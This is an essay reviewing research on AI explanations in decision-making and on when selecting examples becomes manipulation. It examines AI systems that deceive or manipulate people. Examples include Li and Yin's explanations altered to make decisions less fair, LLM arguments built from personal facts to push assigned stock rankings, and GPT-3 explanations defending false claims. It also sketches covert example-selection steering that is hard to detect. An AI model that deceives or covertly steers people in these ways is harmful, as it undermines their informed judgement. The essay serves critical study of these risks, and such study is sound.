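An explanation can change how sure people feel without changing their answers. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction.

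| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction raised accuracy with little change in confidence, while the explanation made people more confident but only about as accurate as before. A person who feels surer may be less likely to ask a colleague or order another test, and an experiment that records only the answers can't detect this. The explanations were not past cases, so the result doesn't show that examples have the same effect, but it is a good reason to measure confidence when testing them.

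The same paper also includes a case where explanations clearly helped. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six. Those who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5 percent of the right ones and found the correct answer on 27.5 percent of the questions it got wrong. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent. Simply agreeing with the AI more often could not have raised both figures.

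On a second set of visual puzzles, when the AI was wrong, the group with written explanations found the correct answer 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for a group that saw the AI's probability for every option. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. This is probably because readers can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, while a description of a visual pattern may sound convincing but be hard to check. If so, examples should help most where people can judge whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

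### Objections to explaining by cases

Dodge argues that designers should generally avoid case-based explanation, here meaning the use of similar training cases to explain what a model did. The first problem is that most models don't work by comparing cases. A nearest-neighbour classifier does, but a random forest or a neural network does not, so showing neighbours gives people a false picture of how those models work. Searching in the network's own representation, as Liu and colleagues do, only partly answers this objection, because the network still doesn't look up cases when it classifies.

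The distance between two cases is also hard to interpret, because a difference that doesn't matter far from the model's decision boundary can change the prediction close to it. The recorded features may also leave out something important. Dodge describes a car insurer that justifies a price by pointing to a similar past customer, Claire, who was 38, drove 850 miles a month and had one accident. Two drivers who match on these facts may still differ in how much they drink or how willing they are to take risks. Any explanation built on incomplete data has this problem, but it is worse for examples because they depend entirely on the two cases being alike.

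Some of these explanations contradict the prediction they are meant to support. Dodge and colleagues had earlier built a system that explained predictions of whether someone would reoffend by reporting how many people with identical features had done so. For 16 percent of the test data, fewer than half of those people had the outcome the model predicted, so the explanation was evidence against the prediction.

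However, the contradiction may be the most useful thing on the screen for the person making the decision. Two wrongly predicted neighbours contradict the model in much the same way, and they helped people catch its errors in the income and biography study. The objection is strong against examples used as proof that the model is right, but much weaker against examples used as evidence about the case, provided the selection rule doesn't filter out the contradictions.

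Showing examples from the training data also requires that the data still be available and that the designer be allowed to show it. A past patient's record may still identify them after their name is removed. A hospital can restrict its archive to staff, but a bank can't so easily show one customer's file to another.

The last objection is that people dislike case-based explanations. Dodge cites a study by Binns and colleagues in which people judged automated decisions less fair when the explanation was a similar case, especially if they could compare it with other styles of explanation. The reoffending study found the same. One participant thought it unfair to judge a defendant by only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended. But participants in both studies were judging whether a machine had treated someone fairly. A pathologist looking for similar tissue may find a past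 case more relevant than a defendant would.

Cases do better when people are asked whether a prediction is convincing. In *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023), 89 people rated explanations for predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system based each prediction on the most similar of 85 recorded pub visits. Participants saw that case alone, with a table or a text comparing it with the new case, or with the most similar case on the other side of the limit. No display had a negative average rating. Ratings also depended on whether the prediction was wrong, and seemed lower for wrong predictions, although nobody told participants which ones were wrong.

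The pair of cases from both sides of the limit, which is neutral support with the prediction added, came last. People found the pair less convincing than the nearest case alone and trusted the system less after seeing it. Gates and colleagues had expected the pair to help people see how far the first case applied. Among those using the standard version of the system, 58 percent rated the single case as more convincing, 15 percent rated the pair as more convincing, and the rest scored them equally.

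About half of the predictions in this study were wrong, so participants were often right to be less convinced. They rated the explanations but made no decisions, so we can't tell whether the second case would have helped them catch errors. A company that chose its display by customer ratings would drop the second case without learning whether it helps.

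## Explanations adjusted to produce a chosen decision

Persuasive support selects examples by the same rule for everyone, whatever each person tends to notice. A designer with records of how people responded to earlier displays can go further by training a program to predict people's decisions from what is on the screen, picking a target decision, and having the program search for the display most likely to produce it.

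Suppose two people compare chest X-rays in different ways. One gives 90 percent of her attention to the shadow in the lung and 10 percent to the outline of the chest, and the other does the reverse. The designer wants both to answer "pneumonia" and has two pneumonia examples to choose from. Example P differs from the test case by 0.1 in shadow and 0.5 in outline. Example Q differs by 0.4 in shadow and 0.1 in outline. The normal example differs by 0.3 in both. Weighting each difference by the reader's attention and using the two-picture formula with c = 10 gives these chances of a "pneumonia" answer:

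| Pneumonia example shown | Reader who looks at the shadow | Reader who looks at the outline |
|---|---|---|
| P | 83% | 17% |
| Q | 33% | 85% |

If both readers see the same pneumonia example, one of them will probably answer "normal". A designer who knows what each reader looks at can show P to one and Q to the other and get the target answer from both more than 80 percent of the time.

The human-compatible representation goes part of the way, but it predicts what crowdworkers in general will find similar, not what a person will decide.

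### Changing the reasons to change the decision

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) carried out the whole procedure with feature explanations, which give each feature of a case a positive or negative weight. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate the weights.

In the study's four tasks, people judged whether someone in a census earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

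To learn how people respond to explanations, Li and Yin recruited 272 people on Prolific. Each made 15 decisions, about 4,080 in all, after being shown the AI's prediction and an explanation. Some explanations came straight from LIME or SHAP. In others, Li and Yin hid or exaggerated some of the weights at random.

A small neural network, the behaviour model, then learned to predict each decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. It also received each feature multiplied by its weight, because people may pay more attention to features the explanation emphasises. On decisions not used in its training, the model was right 65 percent of the time for biased text, 74 percent for income, 76 percent for toxic text and 79 percent for reoffending. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Assuming that people always follow the AI might also beat 50 percent, but Li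 and Yin do not report this comparison.

To produce a new explanation, the computer started with random weights between −1 and 1. It then changed them in small steps, each in the direction that made the target decision more likely according to the behaviour model. It stopped after 100 steps, or earlier if the predicted chance of the target decision reached about 90 percent. Li and Yin ran this five times for each case and averaged the results.

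They also required the new explanation to support the AI's answer, so the sum of its weights had to point the same way as the prediction. Suppose the AI predicts a high income, and the real weights are +0.4 for occupation, +0.3 for education and −0.1 for working hours. Weights of +0.1, +0.5 and −0.5 still add up to a positive number, so they count as support for a high income, but the reader now sees working hours as a strong reason to doubt the prediction.

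This is a weak requirement. The computer starts from random weights and never uses the AI model, so the finished explanation does not show which features the prediction depended on. It is also unclear how well the requirement worked, because Li and Yin do not report how many of the finished explanations met it. Their penalty for breaking it is either 0 or 1, so it cannot guide a search that proceeds by small steps.

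### Less fair and more accurate decisions

In their first evaluation, Li and Yin took the role of an adversary who wants people to treat two groups differently. The target decision depended only on the group and ignored the correct answer:

- Income: high for men, low for women.
- Reoffending: yes for black defendants, no for white defendants.
- Biased text: yes if the text leaned Democratic, no if it leaned Republican.
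- Toxic text: yes if the text targeted white people, no if it targeted black people.

The researchers measured fairness by the gap in error rates between the groups, with a gap of zero counting as fair. In the reoffending task, a false positive occurs when a participant predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the defendant does not. A false negative is the opposite mistake. If participants wrongly predicted reoffending for 40 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 25 percent of the white ones, the false positive gap would be 15 percentage points.

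In the second evaluation, Li and Yin kept the same behaviour models and search but changed the target to a decision that combined the person's unaided decision with the AI's prediction. This combination was generally more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. They aimed to lead people to accept the AI's answer when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong.

In total, 1,189 people took part in the two evaluations. The table compares the altered explanations with those from LIME and SHAP.

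| Task | AI's accuracy | Behaviour model's accuracy | Adversarial target: less fair? | Benign target: more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 74% | Yes, in false positives | Yes |
| Reoffending | 62% | 79% | Yes, in false positives | Yes |
| Biased text | 79% | 65% | Yes, in false negatives | Yes |
| Toxic text | 86% | 76% | Marginal, in false positives | No clear difference |

The adversarial explanations clearly reduced fairness in three of the eight comparisons (four tasks with two kinds of error each). These were in three different tasks, so the explanations worked in most tasks but clearly affected only one kind of error in each. The behaviour model did not need to be very accurate, since both kinds of steering worked for biased text, where it was least accurate.

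With the benign target, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic text, where Li and Yin suggest there was little room for improvement because people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time. As with persuasive support, the gains probably depend on the target usually being right. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the benign explanations helped more than the prediction alone would have.

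Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales for qualities including transparency, usefulness, ease of understanding and similarity to their own reasoning. Neither the adversarial nor the benign explanations received significantly different ratings from the real ones. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly either.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything abnormal in the altered explanations, but the evidence is indirect. Participants gave ratings in a survey but were not asked whether the explanation looked altered, and each saw only one type of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Still, a company that monitored its decision aid only through user ratings would have had no warning that its explanations were making decisions less fair.

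### Choosing examples to teach

Computer scientists had already been teaching people with examples chosen for their predicted effect on the learner. In machine teaching, a program has the right answers and a model of how the learner thinks, and it selects the examples that should teach the learner the right rule fastest.

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, designed a program of this kind for crowdworkers who label images. It assumes that a learner always has some rule in mind, such as "dark ones are moths". The learner sees an image, guesses, and then sees the correct label. If the label agrees with the rule, the learner keeps it. If not, the learner jumps to another rule at random, but is less likely to pick one that earlier examples contradicted. For each contradiction, the chance of picking a rule is multiplied by

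1 / (1 + exp(α × m))

where m is how confidently the rule gave the wrong answer and α is how strongly the learner reacts to contradictions.

Suppose half the learners start with the rule "dark ones are moths" and the other half with the correct rule, "thick-bodied ones are moths". The program can show a very dark, thin-bodied butterfly, which the colour rule misclassifies with high confidence (m = 2). With α = 1, the multiplier is 0.12, and the share of learners using the colour rule falls from 50 to 11 percent. A slightly dark butterfly (m = 0.5) would reduce it only to 27 percent. A dark, thick-bodied moth fits both rules and would change nothing. The program would therefore choose the very dark butterfly.

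Finding the smallest set of examples that brings a learner's error below a chosen level is NP-hard. Singla and colleagues instead add one example at a time, always the one with the largest predicted benefit, and prove that this takes close to the minimum number of examples. They report that the method worked with simulated learners and with crowdworkers on three tasks, which used drawings of two fictional insects, photographs of butterflies and moths, and photographs of woodpeckers. A later paper, *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018), adds forgetting to the learner model, so older examples lose influence, and adapts the examples to each learner during the lesson.

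The teaching program resembles Li and Yin's search because both predict a person's response and choose what to show accordingly. But the teaching program succeeds only if the learner can later classify new images without examples on the screen, so pushing people to the right answer for one image is not enough.

Under the learner model, a teaching program could also mislead people with correctly labelled examples. If the program never shows a dark butterfly, learners who start with the colour rule never see an example that contradicts it, so they never give the rule up. Singla and colleagues assume that learners don't know they are being taught, so these learners would have no reason to ask what the program had left out.

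### Choosing when to help

A program can also use predicted responses to decide whether to show anything at all. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call the benefit of help its value of information:

value = chance of error without help − chance of error with help

If people would misjudge a case 40 percent of the time alone and 25 percent of the time with help, the value of helping is 15 percentage points. If help would raise their errors from 10 to 18 percent, the value is −8 points. When the program can help only a limited number of times, the best policy is to help with the cases of highest value and never with a case of negative value, even if the limit has not been reached.

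A person cannot judge a case for the first time both with and without help, so Giacchetta and colleagues used records in which different people had judged each case under the two conditions. They trained a program on these records to predict the error rates with and without help. For 1,000 emails that people had sorted into legitimate and fraudulent, the help was a model's predicted label. Showing the label every time lowered accuracy from about 79 to 76 percent. When the program chose up to 30 percent of the emails for help, accuracy rose to about 81 percent. A simpler policy gave help where a classifier was least certain, but help is not necessarily good in hard cases, and this policy never did better than giving no help.

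They then compared the program with people who decided for themselves when to ask for help. In two studies, 545 people each classified 20 emails or 20 noisy photographs, with help available for at most 6 or 14 of them. For the photographs, the help was a short list of likely categories. People classified 80 percent of photographs correctly when the program chose when to give help, and 77 percent when they chose for themselves. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent, which is not a significant difference.

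One reason may be that people paid less attention to help they had not requested. On emails, they followed the model's label 85 percent of the time when the program showed it without being asked and 96 percent when they had asked for it. But people ask for help when they are unsure, so they would probably follow it more often even if asking itself made no difference.

The program decides only whether to show help. Giacchetta and colleagues leave the choice of which help to show to future work, so their results don't indicate how to select supporting examples. Their method does show that records of human decisions can serve a much more modest purpose than steering. The program trains on errors measured against the correct answers. If the supplier's preferred answers replaced the correct ones, the same program would decide when help is most likely to persuade people to accept those answers.

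### Explanations written to persuade

Language models make it easy to change an explanation, because a designer can ask for a more persuasive text without using a behaviour model or a search.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how much difference this makes. Their 320 participants judged whether people in a census had a high income or whether secondary-school students would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. One group saw only the prediction, and three others also saw an explanation. The prompts asked for a plain explanation, one in "a persuasive style", or one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

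In one of the extreme texts, a student was "destined to pass" and any other suggestion was a baseless attack on the student's potential. The text always supported the model's real prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time.

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive texts to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Neither accuracy nor the link between how confident people felt and how often they were right differed significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral text than with the AI's prediction alone. Moderately persuasive text had a similar but weaker effect, and with extreme text reliance seemed to fall back slightly.

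The plain explanation had the clearest effect, and open propaganda did not strengthen it. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may have found the extreme texts unconvincing. Participants also learned the correct answer after every case, so they could notice when an enthusiastic argument had been wrong.

More reliance on a model that is usually right should raise accuracy, unless much of the extra reliance is on its mistakes. Further analysis suggested that much of it was. People who saw only the prediction followed right answers noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong answers more often, and in some groups the increase was larger for wrong answers. Display A showed the same pattern in the earlier comparison of reliance on right and wrong predictions.

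Two other results support this but are less certain. People took much longer to decide with the extreme texts, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. More people were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone (30 percent) or neutral text (31 percent) than when they saw either of the two persuasive styles (23 and 24 percent), but that difference could easily be due to chance. None of these analyses was in the study's original plan, so they need repeating.

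Marusich and colleagues also gave the same prompts to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The texts differed between the three styles in much the same way, so the researchers don't expect very different results from people, though this is a guess based on measurements of the texts.

### Arguments fitted to one person

The persuasive texts were the same for every reader. Li and Yin's explanations were too, because their behaviour model used no information about the individual reader. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested arguments written for an individual.

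In one experiment, 240 Americans with some investing experience ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but their names were hidden, and the evidence could support any order. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had told the AI in advance which of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own choice.

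For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that one company had steadier earnings. The researchers separately varied whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality. The company data and the order of the arguments were the same for everyone.

| | Without personal facts | With personal facts |
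|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| How right the AI's ranking was (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| How much the AI influenced them (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

The personal facts roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's tone to the person had no reliable effect.

Participants who received the personal arguments didn't rate the AI as significantly more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. A further check ruled out a moderate difference between the two groups on six of the seven ratings of the AI, leaving only likeability uncertain. Participants did recognise that the AI had tailored its advice to them, and they reported that it had influenced them more, but they still changed their rankings.

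The AI's personal arguments changed the order in which participants ranked the companies, but had no detectable extra effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each one. On a scale from 0 to 100, these likelihood ratings moved about 27 points towards the AI's view after the conversation, whether or not it had used personal facts. No real money was at stake, and since no ranking was correct, the study can't show whether anyone made a worse decision.

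People who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, and they also rated its ranking as less correct. They moved further partly because they had more room to move, but the result shows that people can doubt advice and still shift towards it.

### When the explanation argues for a false answer

All the texts in Marusich and colleagues' study defended the AI's actual prediction. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations generated to defend wrong answers. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, false statements and had it complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." They kept only the explanations that passed their checks, so the experiment tested selected texts rather than typical output.

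Each of the 1,192 participants rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, saw feedback from the AI, and could then change the rating. One group saw only "true" or "false" as feedback, while the other also saw an explanation. About half the feedback was deceptive, and participants learned this only at the end.

Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong label without an explanation did. Deceptive explanations may have had a larger effect than honest ones partly because someone who already has the right answer can't move much closer to it but can move a long way from it.

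People found an explanation less credible when its reason did not support its conclusion, even if the reason was true, and this helped protect them. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not necessarily protect them, and neither did trusting the AI less.

One example in the preprint wrongly treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true. It labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it, although flight recorders are orange. If the data has the same error, the study counted people as deceived when they had learned something true. One trivia item could not account for the results on headlines, but the error shows how much a study of deception depends on correct labels.

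### What would change with selected examples

Li and Yin altered weights and left examples and images to later research. No published study appears to have trained a program on people's responses to selected cases and used it to steer people towards an arbitrary target.

Selecting examples to steer people towards a chosen decision would not be hard. The X-ray archive that Liu and colleagues used has about 950 training images of each class, which makes roughly 900,000 possible pairs for each test case. A computer could predict how people would respond to every pair and show the one most likely to produce the chosen decision.

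The improvement over persuasive support might be small for novices, because under the two-picture formula no pair influences the reader more than the persuasive one. A behaviour model can do better than that pair only if it measures distance more as the reader does, or learns something the formula leaves out, such as that a very distant picture makes people suspicious. The improvement may be larger for doctors, who differ in what they look for.

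With so many pairs to search, the one with the highest predicted effect is also likely to be one whose effect the behaviour model overestimates, just as the highest of nine trial results is usually too high. This may have weakened Li and Yin's explanations as well, because their search could produce combinations of weights unlike any that participants had responded to. Such errors are less likely with real X-rays, because the search can only select existing images.

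For the same reason, steering with examples would be harder to expose. Altered weights misrepresent how the AI reached its prediction, and anyone with access to the model can detect the change by recalculating them. Selected X-rays are real and correctly labelled, so checking them one by one would not reveal the steering. They also don't contain the kind of faulty argument that made some of the explanations in Danry and colleagues' study less credible.

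An experiment could settle much of this by assigning people a target answer unrelated to the truth and comparing a fitted pair of examples with a persuasive pair and a neutral pair. It would need to record people's decisions before and after they see the examples, because ratings of quality and trust did not reveal the effect in either Li and Yin's study or the stock-ranking experiment. Participants should also rate how much the examples influenced them, since perceived influence was the only rating of the AI that rose in Rahman and colleagues' study when the arguments became personal.

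## When selecting examples counts as manipulation

A display with room for two X-rays leaves out about 1,900 others, so its designer has to select, and selection alone can't be what is wrong with persuasive support. It is harder to judge a supplier who sells a hospital a diagnostic tool that uses the persuasive rule, hides the predicted label and doesn't tell doctors how it picks the examples. The supplier hasn't lied, because every image is real and correctly labelled, but the tool still pushes doctors towards an answer.

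People can be manipulated with true information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes that even a purely informational nudge might be manipulative because of which information it presents. A nudge, in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's sense, is a subtle influence that steers people towards better choices without forcing them.

Some defenders of nudges reply that choosing a wording on purpose to steer people isn't manipulation, because every wording steers. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent death rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients accept it with the first wording. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a passenger in a crowded subway car on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into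 people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

The argument is weaker still for X-rays. The surgeon has no obviously neutral wording, but the designer of a diagnostic tool can use neutral support, which ignores the predicted label. Neutral support can also mislead, because it depends on the model's representation. Even so, a designer who uses the persuasive rule instead has chosen to steer the user's judgement.

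### Testing the persuasive rule

Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. Some treat it as pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, but showing a doctor a pair of X-rays doesn't exert pressure. Three other accounts in the encyclopedia fit the case better, defining manipulation as hidden influence, as interference with reasoning, or as trickery. The supplier may hide or disclose the selection rule, and the model may be right or wrong, which gives four variants to test. In the disclosed variants, the doctor sees a notice beside the images explaining how the system chose them.

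Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Roessler and Susser (2019) say that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The doctor sees both X-rays, but can't see that the system picked one because it was close and the other because it was far away. The undisclosed rule is therefore manipulative on this account, even if it leads to the correct diagnosis. Doctors would be unlikely to discover the rule from experience, because people in Li and Yin's study rated altered explanations much like real ones.

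If the notice appears beside the images, the influence is no longer hidden. A sentence on page 40 of a manual would not be enough, because a busy doctor could not easily become aware of it. But even a clear notice might not stop the effect. Enke's participants knew the selection rule, and many still ignored the numbers it had left out. The encyclopedia raises a similar difficulty for the whole account, since guilt trips and peer pressure work openly and most people still call them manipulative.

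Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this is too narrow, because it would cover little except hypnosis or subliminal advertising (if they worked as people imagine). A doctor looking at a persuasive pair is reasoning the whole time. In Massimo Renzo's version, which doesn't require bypassing reason, manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, leading them to do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason.

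The hidden rule fits that description well. The doctor answers "normal" because the normal X-ray looks much closer to the patient's than the pneumonia one does. But the system searched for the least similar pneumonia case, so the size of the gap is almost no evidence about the patient. When the model is right, the doctor answers correctly but for a bad reason.

A doctor who doesn't know that the display conveys a classifier's prediction has no reason to ask how often the classifier is right about patients like this one. This weakens the defence that the display reflects a good reason because the classifier is right 97 percent of the time.

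The trickery account comes in several versions. In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if too much of it goes to less relevant things. More recently, he has described manipulation as inducing a mistake. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered" because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do. In the 1996 version, a belief is faulty if the influencer regards it as such. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard.

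The choice of standard seems to matter when the model is wrong. The supplier doesn't know which predictions are wrong and hopes that none are, so it never means to cause a false diagnosis. It would be odd if the same tool counted as manipulative only on the X-rays the model gets wrong, about three in a hundred, but an objective standard based only on the diagnosis would imply this.

However, the display also affects what the doctor believes about the examples. A doctor who sees one X-ray from each class will naturally assume that both are fair matches for the patient's. The supplier knows that this is always false for the far one, which the system picked because it is unlike the patient's X-ray. The display also draws attention to that image while leaving out the best match from its class. By either standard, the hidden rule induces a mistake even when the diagnosis is correct.

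| Variant | Hidden influence | Interference with reasoning | Faulty belief or attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden, model right | Manipulative | Manipulative: right answer, wrong reason | Manipulative: false belief about the examples |
| Rule hidden, model wrong | Manipulative | Manipulative: wrong answer, wrong reason | Manipulative: false belief about the examples, and often about the patient |
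| Rule disclosed, model right | Not manipulative | Not if the doctor can use the notice | Unclear: the far image may still distract |
| Rule disclosed, model wrong | Not manipulative | Not if the doctor can use the notice; the advice is honest but bad | Unclear, for the same reason |

Whether selecting examples counts as manipulation depends little on whether the model is right, although that matters greatly to the patient. It depends much more on whether the doctor is told about the selection. But a doctor who fully understands this notice will treat the examples as a recommendation, so the supplier might as well show the predicted label.

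Some philosophers doubt that any definition can draw a sharp line around manipulation. Shlomo Cohen instead lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative, including a lack of transparency, the use of psychological weaknesses, unwanted effects, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. The hidden persuasive rule clearly lacks transparency and departs from what a doctor would expect. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it can be more useful to find the feature that prompts the accusation of manipulation and ask whether it is objectionable. Here the feature is a distant example that looks like a fair sample of its class, which neutral support doesn't have even when its examples mislead.

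### Does anyone have to intend it?

In the butterfly study by Liu and colleagues, the neutral examples selected using the ordinary representation misled people badly, but nobody had chosen them to mislead. Most people would call this a fault in the tool rather than manipulation, which suggests that intent matters.

Automated design makes intent harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of a screen and keeps those that produce more of a target behaviour. A supplier of diagnostic tools could similarly test several selection rules and keep the one with which doctors most often agree with the model. That rule would probably resemble the persuasive one, even though nobody at the company had decided to steer anyone.

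If manipulation requires intent, this supplier has not manipulated anyone. Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. A company that selected examples that raised doctors' agreement with its model, and never checked why agreement rose, would fit this description. It could have checked by measuring whether doctors still caught the model's errors.

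### Steering towards the right answer

Suppose the supplier means well and the model is excellent. In the X-ray study, crowdworkers gave 109 more correct answers per 1,000 with persuasive support than with neutral support. Half the X-rays showed pneumonia, so some of the extra mistakes under neutral support were probably missed cases. Even if doctors gained only a tenth as much, a hospital would need a good reason to reject the persuasive display.

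Much of the debate about well-meant manipulation concerns steering people for their own benefit. Here the tool steers the doctor for the patient's sake, which strengthens the case for steering, because a doctor's independence isn't obviously worth a patient's life. In the encyclopedia's clearest case of justified manipulation, which also protects other people, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one common view, this is wrong to some extent, but the lives saved outweigh the wrong. Even then, the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work.

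Liu and colleagues object to aiming only at accuracy because manipulating people can make them more accurate, and they want neutral support to preserve people's agency. But this objection assumes that manipulation is bad even when it improves accuracy, which is the point in dispute. A patient could fairly answer that a doctor's agency matters only as far as it leads to better diagnoses. Hospitals require surgeons to follow safety checks even when the surgeons would rather trust their own judgement.

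This is a strong reply if agency is supposed to matter for its own sake, but it doesn't justify hiding the rule. The hospital could show the prediction openly, along with the model's record, and let the doctor decide how far to trust it. A defender of hidden steering might say that doctors would ignore open advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) offers some support for this, reviewing evidence that people often disregard recommendations they don't trust. But people also follow wrong recommendations blindly, and the X-ray study did not compare persuasive examples with a plain recommendation. Nobody has shown that presenting the prediction openly would work less well.

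The doctor's independence also protects patients directly. Suppose the model is right on 970 of 1,000 X-rays, and a doctor judging independently is right 79 percent of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. The hospital sends every disagreement to a senior radiologist, who is always right.

| | Independent doctor | Steered doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own accuracy | 79% | 90% |
| Disagreements sent to the radiologist | 227 | 70 |
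| Model errors among them (of 30) | 24 | 2 |
| Model errors that get through | 6 | 28 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 99.2% | 97.0% |

The steered doctor here agrees with the model 93 percent of the time, whether the model is right or wrong, which would explain the crowdworkers' 90 percent accuracy with persuasive support. When the two agree, their answer is right 97 percent of the time, the same rate as for the model's answers without a doctor's review.

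The comparison makes the independent doctor look better than it should, because both people and models tend to misread difficult X-rays and the radiologist has three times as many cases to check. It still shows that a display can raise one person's score while making the hospital's whole procedure less safe.

The steered doctor also remains responsible for the diagnosis. Miller argues that recommendations with one-sided explanations take control away from people who are still accountable for the decision. He compares advice from two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and three chose Bluster.

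Hidden persuasive support looks neutral because it shows one X-ray for each diagnosis and makes no open recommendation, but the choice of X-rays acts as a recommendation. If a doctor then misses a case of pneumonia, the hospital's records may show only that the doctor compared two real X-rays and chose the wrong diagnosis, so the doctor can't point to any bad advice.

Doctors could agree to the persuasive rule in advance, just as someone might ask a friend to talk them out of a third drink. Their consent would answer much of the complaint about deception, but it would not restore the independent check that the patient relies on, and the patient would not have agreed to the rule.

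### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The techniques must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.

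The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* draws from them four conditions and a causal link, all of which must hold for the ban to apply. The table applies them to the hidden persuasive rule.

| Condition | Does the hidden persuasive rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system | Yes. |
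| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguably. The images are in full view, so the technique isn't subliminal, but it exploits the habit of choosing the closer match without the doctor's knowledge. |
| The technique appreciably impairs an informed decision and produces one the person would not otherwise have made | Probably, for some X-rays. The display would have to do more than lawful persuasion does. |
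| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to that person or someone else | Uncertain. A missed pneumonia can be a significant harm to the patient, but the tool may prevent more errors than it causes. |
| There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm | Possibly, when the model was wrong. The doctor might have made the same mistake without the tool. |

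The condition about harm is the main obstacle. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists systems that the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm, including those that use subliminal techniques to help people make healthy choices, such as giving up smoking. So even covert steering can fall outside the ban when it is good for people. A supplier would argue that the same applies to a tool that makes diagnoses more accurate, while a patient whose pneumonia went unnoticed would reply that the harm in that one case is enough for the ban to apply. The guidelines list factors such as severity, scale and reversibility, but these don't settle whether the errors a tool prevents can offset the ones it causes.

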